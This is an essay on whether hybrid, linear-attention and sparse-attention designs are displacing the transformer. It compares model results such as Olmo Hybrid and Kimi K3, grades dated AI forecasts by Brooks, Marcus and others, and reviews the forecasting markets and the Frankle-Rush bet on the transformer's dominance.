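All of these are recurrent networks, the kind the transformer displaced because they were slow to train. The new ones avoid that problem because their updates are linear. Two steps, h₁ = a₁h₀ + x₁ and h₂ = a₂h₁ + x₂, combine into one: h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂x₁ + x₂). A chip can merge neighboring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. Older recurrent networks applied a nonlinear function at every step, so their steps couldn't be merged this way.

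### Hybrids and diffusion

A hybrid uses linear attention or a state-space model in most layers and ordinary attention in the rest, commonly with three such layers for every one of ordinary attention. Some linear layers can track something that changes many times, such as which cup hides the ball in a shell game, while ordinary attention is better at finding one entry in a long list. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid language models, ordinary attention does the lookup, but the linear layers help build the query that determines what it finds.

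A diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks or noise and improves the whole passage over several rounds, filling in many tokens at once rather than producing one after another. Dubach reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, matched Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, and that Google's Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens a second. But LLaDA is built from transformer layers, so the transformer could remain in use even if diffusion replaced writing one token at a time.

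### What changed after 2023

Researchers have tried to make attention more efficient for most of the transformer's history. The pseudonymous writer Gwern compiled a bibliography of dozens of attempts and concluded in mid-2023 that standard transformers were still "surprisingly competitive". No variant had replaced them in more than a few niches. Gwern also cited a 2021 study that tested many proposed changes to the transformer and found smaller gains than their inventors had claimed.

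That summary was fair at the time but is now out of date. Developers have since trained hybrids at the largest scale and compared them more carefully with transformers. In October 2025, Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion weights, beat a full-attention model trained the same way while cutting the cache by up to 75%.

The most detailed public comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, started from the institute's own transformer, Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights. Three-quarters of its layers attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens. The researchers replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Later results were more mixed:

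| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU Pro) | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| New coding problems (LBPP) | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| Finding information in 4,000 tokens (RULER) | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| The same in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| The same, with a different method of extending the hybrid to long texts | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025), after further training | 20.4 | 10.2 |

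The paper's headline gain on long texts is 14.1 points, but it falls to 6 when both models use the same method for handling longer texts. In mathematics, the hybrid scored half as much as the transformer, which would matter to anyone who wanted a reasoning model. But the researchers had reused a training recipe designed for the transformer, and the gap was only 2.4 points at an earlier stage.

Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical data. At about a billion weights, the transformer's average error was 0.682 bits per byte of text, against 0.677 for a network made entirely of Gated DeltaNet layers, 0.669 for the hybrid and 0.718 for a network based on Mamba-2. They project that at 70 billion weights, a transformer would need about 1.9 times as much data as a hybrid to reach the same error. This extrapolates from models about a seventieth of that size, though the extrapolation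 did predict the error of their 7-billion-weight models to within 0.3%.

Models with no ordinary attention have done much worse on long texts. Falcon Mamba, which has 7 billion weights, scored 68.2 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, 4.7 at 32,000 and zero at 64,000. Its developers used different data and may not have trained it for such long texts, but a fixed-size memory would be expected to fail this way.

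### Why MiniMax went back

MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a hybrid for its Text-01 model in January 2025 and returned to full attention for M2 that October. In MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the head of M2's pretraining wrote that methods needing less computation than full attention were still some way from definitely beating it. Small hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, including MMLU, according to LMSYS (2025). Larger hybrids did worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining clues from different parts of a long document.

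This is a reason to be cautious about the Olmo result, since MMLU is also where that hybrid's savings looked largest. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) offers some theoretical support for MiniMax's experience. It studies a task in which each answer is needed to look up the next, and proves that even exponentially more linear layers add little if there are few full-attention layers.

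However, at least some of MiniMax's tests may have been unfair to hybrids. Tscholak explains in *MiniMax M2* that the company converted a model already trained with full attention. That training had made certain parts of the attention layers essential for retrieval, and MiniMax couldn't reliably identify all of them. Choosing which layers to keep is hard even in a small model, because there are 134,596 ways to keep six attention layers out of 24. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this choice as a central problem in converting a transformer. A model trained as a hybrid from the start doesn't have to preserve behavior learned with full attention.

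### The leading open models of 2026

The best counterexample to MiniMax's conclusion is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Three of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the fourth uses full attention (Neurohive, *Kimi K3 Review*). The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models that summer, with a score of 57.1, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 51.1 for the next open model (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). The model also did well on long programming tasks, where a serious weakness in multi-hop reasoning should have shown up.

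K3 shows that a hybrid can be among the best models in the world, but it doesn't show how much of that performance comes from the hybrid architecture. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2, and attributes the gain to several changes in architecture, training and data together.

DeepSeek kept attention in every layer and reduced the computing it needs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses groups of neighboring tokens into single entries. In some layers, a scoring step that takes little computing then selects the most relevant entries, and attention uses only those. With a million tokens of text, the larger version needs 27% of the computing per new token and 10% of the cache that the previous model needed. The report calls this "hybrid attention", but it combines two kinds of attention, neither of which is linear.

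By September DeepSeek had gone further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), in which the main cache takes 890 bytes per token. That is less than a gigabyte for a million tokens, compared with Dubach's 320 gigabytes for an older design. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation for each new token by only a quarter. This removes much of the reason to switch to linear attention, at least for companies that mainly want to save money.

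| Model | Total weights | How its layers handle earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Hybrid: three linear layers to one with full attention |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | Hybrid: 18 linear layers and 6 with full attention |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | Hybrid: 85% Mamba-2 layers and 15% attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Compressed attention, sparse in some layers |
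| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | About 748 billion | Compressed sparse attention in all but the first two layers |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | Full attention in all 62 layers |

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes the Qwen layout, and Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes the M2 layout. MiniMax has since changed course again, moving to sparse attention in its M3 series, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. These developers disagree about what should supplement or replace full attention, but few still want to use it in every layer.

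The designs of many closed models, including the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are not public in enough detail to show whether they are standard transformers. Any of these companies could have adopted a hybrid or a more unusual design without outsiders knowing. Claims that every frontier model is still a standard transformer, or that the field has moved on, are therefore partly guesswork.

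### What the insiders think

Two of the transformer's eight inventors took opposite sides in a public debate in San Francisco on May 5, 2026. Łukasz Kaiser, who later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued for the transformer. Llion Jones, now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, joined Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI on the "post-transformer" side. The previous October, Jones had said he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and worried that the field had become too narrow to find what comes next.

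Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) advertised the debate as a tongue-in-cheek boxing match, with a "clapometer" to pick the winner. The debate is not evidence about which architecture is better, because Pathway organized it and develops a rival architecture, and the other two speakers challenging the transformer also work for companies that research alternatives.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has less obvious reason to criticize the transformer. Dubach reports that Altman told a group of students he would bet that someone will find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", the leading recurrent networks before 2017. Altman gave no date in that remark, and today's hybrids don't meet his standard. Halving the training data needed is valuable, but it is a smaller gain than the transformer's, which made it practical to train models on far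 more text than before.

### The hardware lottery

A design better than the transformer could still fail to replace it. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, whether or not they are the best. Neural networks lost out to other methods for decades, until researchers ran them on graphics chips made for video games.

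Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who had bet against the transformer's continued dominance, applied the argument to the transformer in a 2022 CS224U podcast episode. Today's chips suit the matrix multiplications that make up most of a transformer, and Rush thought it would be quite a coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on them were also the smartest. Because the transformer works, he said, chip makers design for it, which makes it work even better and makes it harder for rival architectures to catch up. He also expected companies to be conservative, because they have to plan very large models years in advance.

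The Olmo project ran into the software side of this problem. Its hybrid gave poor answers unless the researchers turned off some standard speed optimizations, and with those off, it generated text more slowly than the transformer. Later software fixes removed much of the speed difference. Moonshot likewise had to write new caching code so that others could run K3 efficiently.

Suppose a transformer costs $100 million to train and a hybrid of equal quality costs $60 million. If the hybrid fails, the company has to train the transformer too and pays $160 million in total. On cost alone, the hybrid is worth trying if its chance of failure is below 40%. But a failed run could also put the company months behind its competitors, which may matter more to it than the money.

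Chris Potts, the podcast's host, doubted that the transformer's success was an accident. He suggested that doing many simple operations in parallel and combining the results flexibly might just be a good way to cope with the world, in which case chips and networks would tend toward it anyway. Rush didn't know how anyone could test this. The word "lottery" is also a problem, because the transformer's designers deliberately chose a form of attention that ran efficiently, which is a merit according to Sutton's bitter lesson.

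Hooker's argument is better at explaining why replacing the transformer has taken so long than at predicting whether it will be replaced. Designers of linear attention have learned to express it as matrix multiplications too, so it now runs well on the same chips as the transformer. A company has also trained a hybrid with 2.8 trillion weights, the kind of risk Rush thought companies would avoid.

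### When a model stops being a transformer

In 2022 Rush said that code for a transformer from 2017 would still look much like the current version. That is no longer true, even of models still called transformers. According to DeepSeek's V4 report, the model retains the transformer architecture, but it has changed the attention, the connections between layers and the way each layer processes a token. What a developer calls a model is therefore weak evidence of whether the transformer is being displaced.

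Counting layers gives a clearer answer, though not an obviously better one. The answer depends on how many layers must use ordinary attention for a model to count as a transformer. If most must, Moonshot has already moved away from the transformer, but if one is enough, K3 and nearly every other hybrid are still transformers.

K3's full-attention layers, which make up a quarter of the network, still compare every pair of tokens, so ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many comparisons in those layers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes much closer to using a constant amount of computation per token. By this measure, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is presented as a transformer, has moved further from the original transformer than K3, which is a hybrid.

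The most useful test of whether the transformer is being displaced is probably whether new models still need to look up individual earlier tokens. Hybrids and models using DeepSeek's sparse attention do, while pure linear models compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. Hybrids may be a halfway stage, as recurrent networks with attention were before the transformer dropped recurrence. This time attention could be dropped instead, but the poor results of pure recurrent models on long texts suggest that it will be harder to drop than recurrence was.

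On this test, the transformer would be displaced only if a model without any such lookup matched the best transformers and hybrids on long, difficult tasks, and other leading developers adopted its design. No published model had met these conditions by early December 2026. But the standard transformer, with full attention in every layer, already seems to be losing its place among open models.

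## Dated predictions by individual researchers and how they turned out

Even the hybrid models of 2026 are deep networks that learn from data. Several researchers had expected a bigger change by now, and a few gave a date for it. Others predicted just as confidently that a particular method would prevail. Many of these predictions are now old enough to check.

### Rodney Brooks's list

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. (He is not Frederick Brooks, who wrote "No Silver Bullet".) On January 1, 2018, he posted more than 40 predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. He observed in the same post that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstration.

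Many of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" some year. Such a prediction succeeds if nothing happens, and new technologies are usually late, so his many correct grades are less impressive than they look. Several of the AI entries were riskier:

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | His own grade |
|---|---|---|
| The technical press reports on the limits of deep learning | By 2018 | Correct |
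| The popular press has stories "that the era of Deep Learning is over" | By 2020 | Correct |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Too pessimistic, as it happened sooner |
| A "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" | 2023 to 2027 | Correct |
| A conversational agent with long-term context is in wide use | 2025 | Too optimistic |

Brooks was probably too generous in scoring his prediction that the popular press would declare deep learning finished in 2020. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) thought reporters were "still not quite at the tipping point". A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) counted the prediction as met, citing an article in *The Economist* about AI's limitations. But falling short of the hype is not the same as being finished. Karen Hao's 2019 article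 in *MIT Technology Review* would have been better evidence, although that magazine is closer to the technical press. Brooks was predicting what reporters would write, so he could have been right even if deep learning wasn't finished.

### Whether an LLM is "beyond deep learning"

In January 2021, Brooks saw no real candidates for the next big thing. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) considered three: transformers, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and unsupervised learning (learning from unlabeled data). All three seemed to him to be "derivatives of deep learning", and he wrote that he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if they were all he got.

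In 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that papers about AI's next big thing already existed. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, leaned toward neuro-symbolic AI as the next big thing, meaning the mixture of neural networks and symbolic methods that Gary Marcus favors. By January 2024 he had settled on LLMs, and he counted his prediction as correct because the transformer paper came out in 2017. "So I am going to claim victory", he wrote, in a passage that New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) reproduces. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, still counted the prediction as correct but admitted that in 2018 he had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs.

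The transformer was a reason for a bad grade in 2022 and a good grade in 2024, although it was a form of deep learning in both years.

The fairest grade for Brooks's prediction is that he was right about a new kind of model but, so far, not about a new approach to learning, which has until the end of 2027 to appear. In his favor, he described the next big thing in 2022 as whatever replaced deep learning as the "go to hot topic", and LLMs did become the hot topic. He also argued in 2023 that ChatGPT contains much more than a plain deep network and might even count as neuro-symbolic. But LLMs are still built on deep networks, as Brooks wrote in 2026.

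If Brooks's grade stands, luck alone doesn't easily explain it. He needed no big things in AI from 2018 to 2022 and at least one from 2023 to 2027. If big things appear at random, at a constant rate, and x is the chance of none in a given five years, the probability of that is x(1 − x), which is at most 25% whatever the rate. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a month before his predicted period began. His date is right only because he wrote "generally agreed upon", and general agreement took a few more months. Brooks readily says that he was lucky with the date.

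Brooks had worked out from the history of AI roughly when something big would arrive, but he did worse when he judged the technology itself. In January 2021 he wrote that GPT-3's rambling would keep it from being "part of any serious product". That June, GitHub began testing Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. In January 2023 he predicted that LLMs "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off. A year later, Brooks (2024) called ChatGPT and similar systems the "indisputable next big thing".

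### His predictions for 2036

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions that run until January 1, 2036, two of them about AI methods (Brooks 2025, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*). He expects LLMs that can explain which data led to their outputs to be "key" to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also expects companies to surround LLMs with other software that keeps them "boxed in", and to compete mainly on that software.

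The part about boxing in is holding up. Coding agents already depend heavily on the tools and tests around the model, and Brooks has seen ads on San Francisco buses for a company that sells controls for AI. The part about explanation is harder to judge. He counts the links that Google's Gemini provides as a step toward it, but readers can use a link only to check a claim, not to find which training data produced it. LLMs are already in wide use without that kind of explanation, so the prediction has failed if "key" means necessary for wide use. If it means necessary for good use, people may never agree on whether the prediction came true.

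His other prediction is about the artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. Brooks points out that the design dates from 1960 or earlier and is extremely primitive by the standards of modern neuroscience. Training now costs billions of dollars, and the largest models don't fit on a phone, so companies have a strong financial reason to look for better neurons and better ways to connect and train them. He expects several promising candidates by 2036 but no clear winner, and thinks displacing the current approach will take much longer.

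In 2018 Brooks expected something "beyond deep learning" by 2027, but he now expects the foundations of deep learning to survive until at least 2036, which is close to a reversal. The new forecast fits an estimate he has since published in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, before anyone deploys it. By that estimate, a method that will become dominant by 2036 probably exists already, at least as an idea.

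Brooks also cut back the original exercise in late July 2026, when he graded seven predictions up to 18 months early and dropped the long tables from future updates (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Six of the seven were "no earlier than" predictions, and settling them early seems reasonable. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US car sales in 2025, for example, so they were not going to reach 30% in 2026. That leaves 19 predictions open, none due before 2030. The AI predictions still open are all about what robots and AI systems will be able to do, such as match a dog's apparent intelligence, and not about methods. For methods he now relies on his 2025 predictions, which are vaguer than his 2018 ones.

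### Gary Marcus on the limits of deep learning

Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018, the same month as Brooks's list. He described ten limits of deep learning, including that it needed enormous amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations, was hard to interpret, couldn't inherently tell causes from correlations, and gave answers that people couldn't fully trust. He thought deep learning might be approaching a wall, but he wanted to keep it as one tool among several.

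Much of Marcus's list still applies. LLMs train on trillions of words, nobody can reliably trace an answer to particular weights, and models still state falsehoods fluently. Other parts have held up poorly. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as clauses nested inside a sentence, but LLMs now handle these routinely. They can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, so the need for large amounts of data is less of a problem for users, though not for developers.

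In March 2022 he went further in an essay for *Nautilus*, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that researchers had shown only that bigger models get better at measures such as predicting the next word, not that they comprehend more, and he doubted that the trend would last. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 within a month, ChatGPT in November and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March. If the wall meant a limit on what deep learning could do, nobody has reached it yet. Few readers would have taken the title to mean only that models would remain unreliable, but if that was his claim, he was largely right.

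That December, before GPT-4 was released, Marcus made a much better set of seven predictions about it. He was right about five: GPT-4 made foolish errors, reasoned unreliably, often invented facts, fell short of AGI and left the problem of aligning AI with human wishes unsolved. He also expected that developers wouldn't be able to connect its output reliably to other programs. This was fair in early 2023, but LLM agents now run other programs for hours at a time. His last prediction, that LLMs will be only part of the route to AGI, is still unresolved. His predictions were specific and could be checked soon, which is rare, but they were also fairly safe, because in most of them he predicted only that known flaws would remain in the next version.

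### Filip Piekniewski's AI winter

On May 28, 2018, Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published a widely read blog post titled *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. He compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is nearly certain to come but impossible to time. He gave no date but thought the winter would come "perhaps sooner rather than later".

His best evidence was self-driving cars. A test car from Uber had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March, and he thought the companies' promises were unrealistic. He was right about that. Brooks had collected 23 industry forecasts about driverless cars, and none of the 17 with target dates up to the end of 2021 had come true. But the technology did eventually work well enough for Waymo to run driverless taxis in five major US cities in 2025, with people helping the cars remotely when they got stuck.

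Piekniewski also argued that deep learning didn't scale. Networks had grown enormously since AlexNet in 2012, and he asked whether a network with 1,000 times as many weights was 1,000 times as capable. OpenAI's scaling measurements in 2020 confirmed that it wasn't. But even if capability grows more slowly than size, companies can justify a larger network when the improvement is worth more than it costs. That was the case for language, where OpenAI published the first GPT model two weeks after his post.

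More than eight years later, the winter hasn't come. Even if the market fall of 2026 turned into one, it would hardly count as "sooner".

Marcus, Piekniewski and Kenneth Church all identified real weaknesses. Church, for instance, was right that the language models of 2011 couldn't relate distant words. But all three wrongly inferred how the field would respond. A weakness leaves room for a better method, but nobody may have one yet. Companies also often find it easier to patch the method they have, for example by giving an LLM a calculator, than to replace it.

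### People who predicted that a method would win

Optimists haven't done any better. Edward Feigenbaum's case for expert systems was partly a forecast about Japan. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck doubted that Japan's ten-year project would fully succeed, but thought even partial success could give Japan the dominant position in computing. Japan did not gain that position. Feigenbaum's next book on the subject, *The Rise of the Expert Company*, came out in 1988, when the market for expert systems was already collapsing.

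Feigenbaum had better reasons for his view than this record suggests. He argued that a program's power comes mostly from what it knows, not from how cleverly it reasons. LLMs, which are trained on a huge amount of human writing, give this some support. In the 1970s he also identified the main bottleneck, getting knowledge out of experts and into the program, but he wrongly expected people to overcome it by hand.

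Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the best-known failed prediction in favor of the method. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Brooks (2025) judges that this was wrong in 2021 and still wrong in 2025, and says that we need more radiologists than ever, although they use deep learning tools. Deep learning kept improving, but the forecast failed because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job.

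Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay on Software 2.0 has held up better, partly because it gave no dates. His forecasts for vision, speech and games were correct. He also expected a large share of future programmers to collect, clean and label data for networks instead of maintaining complicated programs. Some do, but in 2026 far more use LLMs to write ordinary code. Karpathy was right about the approach to learning but did not foresee LLMs, the kind of model that would change programming most, which he later named Software 3.0.

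### The predictions side by side

| Claim | Made | Level | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum: even partial success could make Japan dominant in computing | 1983 | Approach (symbolic AI) | About 1992 | Wrong |
| Hinton: deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2016 | Approach | 2021 | Wrong |
| Karpathy: many programmers work on data instead of code | 2017 | Approach | None | Mostly wrong so far |
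| Brooks: a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2018 | Approach as worded, kind of model as graded | 2023 to 2027 | Right about the kind of model; no new approach yet |
| Brooks: press stories that deep learning's era is over | 2018 | Approach, as seen by the press | 2020 | Doubtful |
| Marcus: ten limits of deep learning | 2018 | Approach | None | Many remain |
| Piekniewski: an AI winter is on its way | 2018 | Wave | None | Hasn't happened |
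| Brooks: GPT-3 won't be in a serious product | 2021 | Kind of model | None | Wrong within months |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | Approach | Already happening | Wrong about progress, largely right about reliability |
| Marcus: seven predictions about GPT-4 | December 2022 | Kind of model | 2023 | Five right, one since overtaken, one open |
| Brooks: LLMs "may find a niche" | 2023 | Kind of model | None | Wrong |
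| LeCun: LLMs have three to five years left | January 2025 | Kind of model | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Brooks: no clear successor to today's artificial neurons | March 2025 | Approach | 2036 | Open |

Nobody in the table correctly predicted the end of an approach to machine learning. Adding Pedro Domingos's prediction that a new approach would lead in the 2020s wouldn't change that. The most accurate predictions were that existing flaws would persist.

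### Which predictions people remember

This table is not a fair sample of what researchers expected, because the people in it are famous and many of their predictions are famous for being bold. Suppose 40 people each make a bold prediction with an independent 5% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Whoever is right may then become known for predicting it, while people forget most of the others.

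Failed predictions can also be memorable, especially when they are badly timed. Far more people would have forgotten Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" if ChatGPT had not come out eight months later.

Lists of past predictions rarely include undramatic ones. The transformer's inventors wrote in 2017 that they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. Other researchers soon did all three, but the sentence reads like a routine plan, and hardly anyone cites it as a forecast. A researcher who predicted every January that the next year's best systems would again be deep networks would have been right every year since 2013, but newspapers would probably not have printed the prediction.

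Predictions also become bolder when they are retold. In January 2024 Brooks warned that another AI winter might be near. IFLScience reported this under the headline *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts* (2024), a dated forecast that Brooks had never made and that turned out to be wrong. Drew McDermott, by contrast, got credit for predicting the AI winter of the 1980s, although he had called the scenario he described unlikely.

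Brooks's method protects well against this. He published all his predictions at once, has not changed their wording and has reviewed the failures every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) could therefore check his record instead of relying on a few famous quotations. But Brooks grades his own predictions, and he never defined "beyond deep learning" in advance. Had he written in 2018 whether a new kind of deep network would count, he couldn't have reached opposite verdicts on the transformer in 2022 and 2024.

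## What forecasting platforms, bets and expert panels have said

Rodney Brooks graded his own predictions and decided only years later what "beyond deep learning" meant. Forecasting platforms and formal bets make it harder to choose a definition late, because someone has to write down the conditions that settle a question, called resolution criteria, before anyone knows the answer.

The websites Metaculus and Manifold host many of the public forecasts about AI methods. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast. On Manifold, people trade shares with play money. A "yes" share pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.64 implies a 64% chance.

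### Questions whose dates have passed

In June 2018, three weeks after Filip Piekniewski wrote that an AI winter was coming, Anthony (2018) posted *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* on Metaculus. Anthony defined the index in the question and invited forecasts of its value at the end of 2021. The 79 participants expected −0.632, and the result was −0.5.

Both numbers are index values, not percentages or sums of money, and whether the gap of 0.13 is large depends on how much the index normally moves. The −0.5 is easier to interpret knowing that it comes from 2021, a boom year in which companies and investors put a record amount into AI. The forecasters expected a value fairly close to it, and they had to enter their last forecasts a year before the period ended.

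A later Metaculus question, *Will large language models become the state of the art* (2023), was about whether LLMs would overtake other kinds of model in machine translation in 2023. Forty-five forecasters gave this a 98% chance, and the question resolved yes that December. The forecast was not difficult, because the question had opened only in September, when much of the evidence was already available. Google didn't begin adding its Gemini models to Google Translate until two years later, which shows that a method can stay in use for years after a better one exists.

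In July 2020, Matthew Barnett posted the most direct forecasting question about the transformer's lifespan, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, on Metaculus. He asked whether such designs would still lead language modeling in December 2025. Forecasters put the chance at 85% in October 2024 and at 94% by November 2025, when 66 people had taken part. The answer was almost certainly yes. Google, for instance, described Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of that winter, as transformer-based.

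Manifold traders were less sure about a nearly identical question, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art.) This question has stricter conditions for a successor, which must differ from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks. It also resolves in the transformer's favor if the comparison is too close to call. Both rules favor the transformer, so the price should have been higher than the Metaculus forecast, but it was only 68% in December 2024, before rising to 97% a year later.

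The Brier score is one way to compare such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the answer to both questions was yes, the 85% forecast scores (1 − 0.85)², or about 0.02, and the 68% forecast scores about 0.10. Metaculus therefore did better, but its forecast may not have required much insight, because the Lindy formula, which uses only the transformer's age, would have given about 87% in October 2024.

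### The Frankle-Rush wager

In 2022 the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle of Harvard and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech made a public bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still be in first place on "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on January 1, 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush bet that it won't.

Rush explained his side on the CS224U podcast that October. He had become interested in S4, an early state-space model that was doing well on several tasks. He had also just prepared a talk on five years of changes to transformers, and had concluded that their core structure was the same in every important way. He wanted to believe that a lab with a fairly small budget could still develop something radically different. But he had already lost confidence, because he expected companies to be cautious. "I think I'm going to lose this bet", he told the host, Chris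 Potts. He said the bet was as much about how scientists behave as about language processing.

Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count as a different architecture. Rush wasn't sure about one built mostly from transformer blocks, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that copies the wager, a trader asked about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Another trader reported asking Rush, who said such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. Someone also asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with state-space layers, but neither bettor gave a ruling.

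Manifold's market price was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. By then 129 people had traded. One said he sold his "no" shares because he expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

Metaculus forecasters were much more confident about the same proposition. Two users, Aldred and elifland, posted it on the site in May 2024. According to Metaculus, the community forecast was 72% that October, with 13 forecasters, and later rose to 90%, with 16. By November 2025 it was 98%.

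Disagreement about AI can't easily explain a gap of around 40 points between two forecasts of the same event. Anyone on Manifold who believed the 98% could have bought "yes" shares at 56% and expected to make about 75% by the start of 2027. Somebody probably would have done so if the market used real money, but many people don't bother when it's play money. Those who did consider it may have worried about how Frankle and Rush would treat hybrids.

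Frankle is very likely to win. With less than four weeks left, he could plausibly lose only if the two men decided that hybrids aren't "Transformer-like". Even then, hybrids would have to lead on most tasks, and Moonshot's hybrid, Kimi K3, ranked only fourth in the summer of 2026. Hybrids might lead if one of the top closed models turned out to be a hybrid too, but Rush would have to know that to claim victory.

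### Smaller markets with different rules

Other Manifold markets on the transformer have very few traders, but they show how much the rules for settling these markets differ. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, published 30 forecasting questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Carlini (2025) analyzes the spread of readers' answers. Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* copies one of these questions. The outcome depends on whether someone from 2017 would recognize the core idea of the best AI system as a transformer, as they would with Meta's Llama 3.

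Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* covers text, images and time series, and resolves yes only if transformers lose their lead in most of these areas. In Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, the market's creator alone judges which model is best. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* counts a significant fusion of the transformer with other components as a new architecture if the model is also significantly better than earlier LLMs in some way.

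| Market or question | Deadline | People | Chance that the transformer stays | Does a hybrid like Kimi K3 count as a transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's Metaculus question | December 2025 | 66 | 94% (November 2025) | Probably, as "transformer derived" |
| Major change of architecture | January 2026 | 70 | 97% (December 2025) | Yes |
| Frankle-Rush, on Manifold | January 1, 2027 | 129 | 64% (April 2026) | Unsettled |
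| Significant new architecture | End of 2026 | 20 | 73% (April 2026) | Arguably not |
| Best multimodal model | End of 2027 | 10 | 63% (October 2025) | Up to the creator |
| Loss of dominance | End of 2027 | 6 | 85% (April 2026) | Unclear |
| Carlini's question | January 1, 2027 | 4 | 80% | Unclear |
| Carlini's question | January 1, 2030 | 4 | 52% | Unclear |

The 73% is the chance that no model meets the market's conditions, which includes the case where a new architecture appears but doesn't beat existing LLMs.

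Carlini's question is the only one in the table that extends to 2030. Its two prices imply that if the transformer still leads in January 2027, it has a 65% chance (52 divided by 80) of leading three years later. The Lindy formula gives a nine-year-old design a 75% chance of lasting another three years. Only four people traded on the question, and they used play money, so we can't tell from their prices which estimate is closer.

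### What the first AGI will be built on

The most popular Metaculus question about an AI method is Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In October 2024, 267 forecasters gave a median probability of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. In November, the median was the same and the mean was 85.1%.

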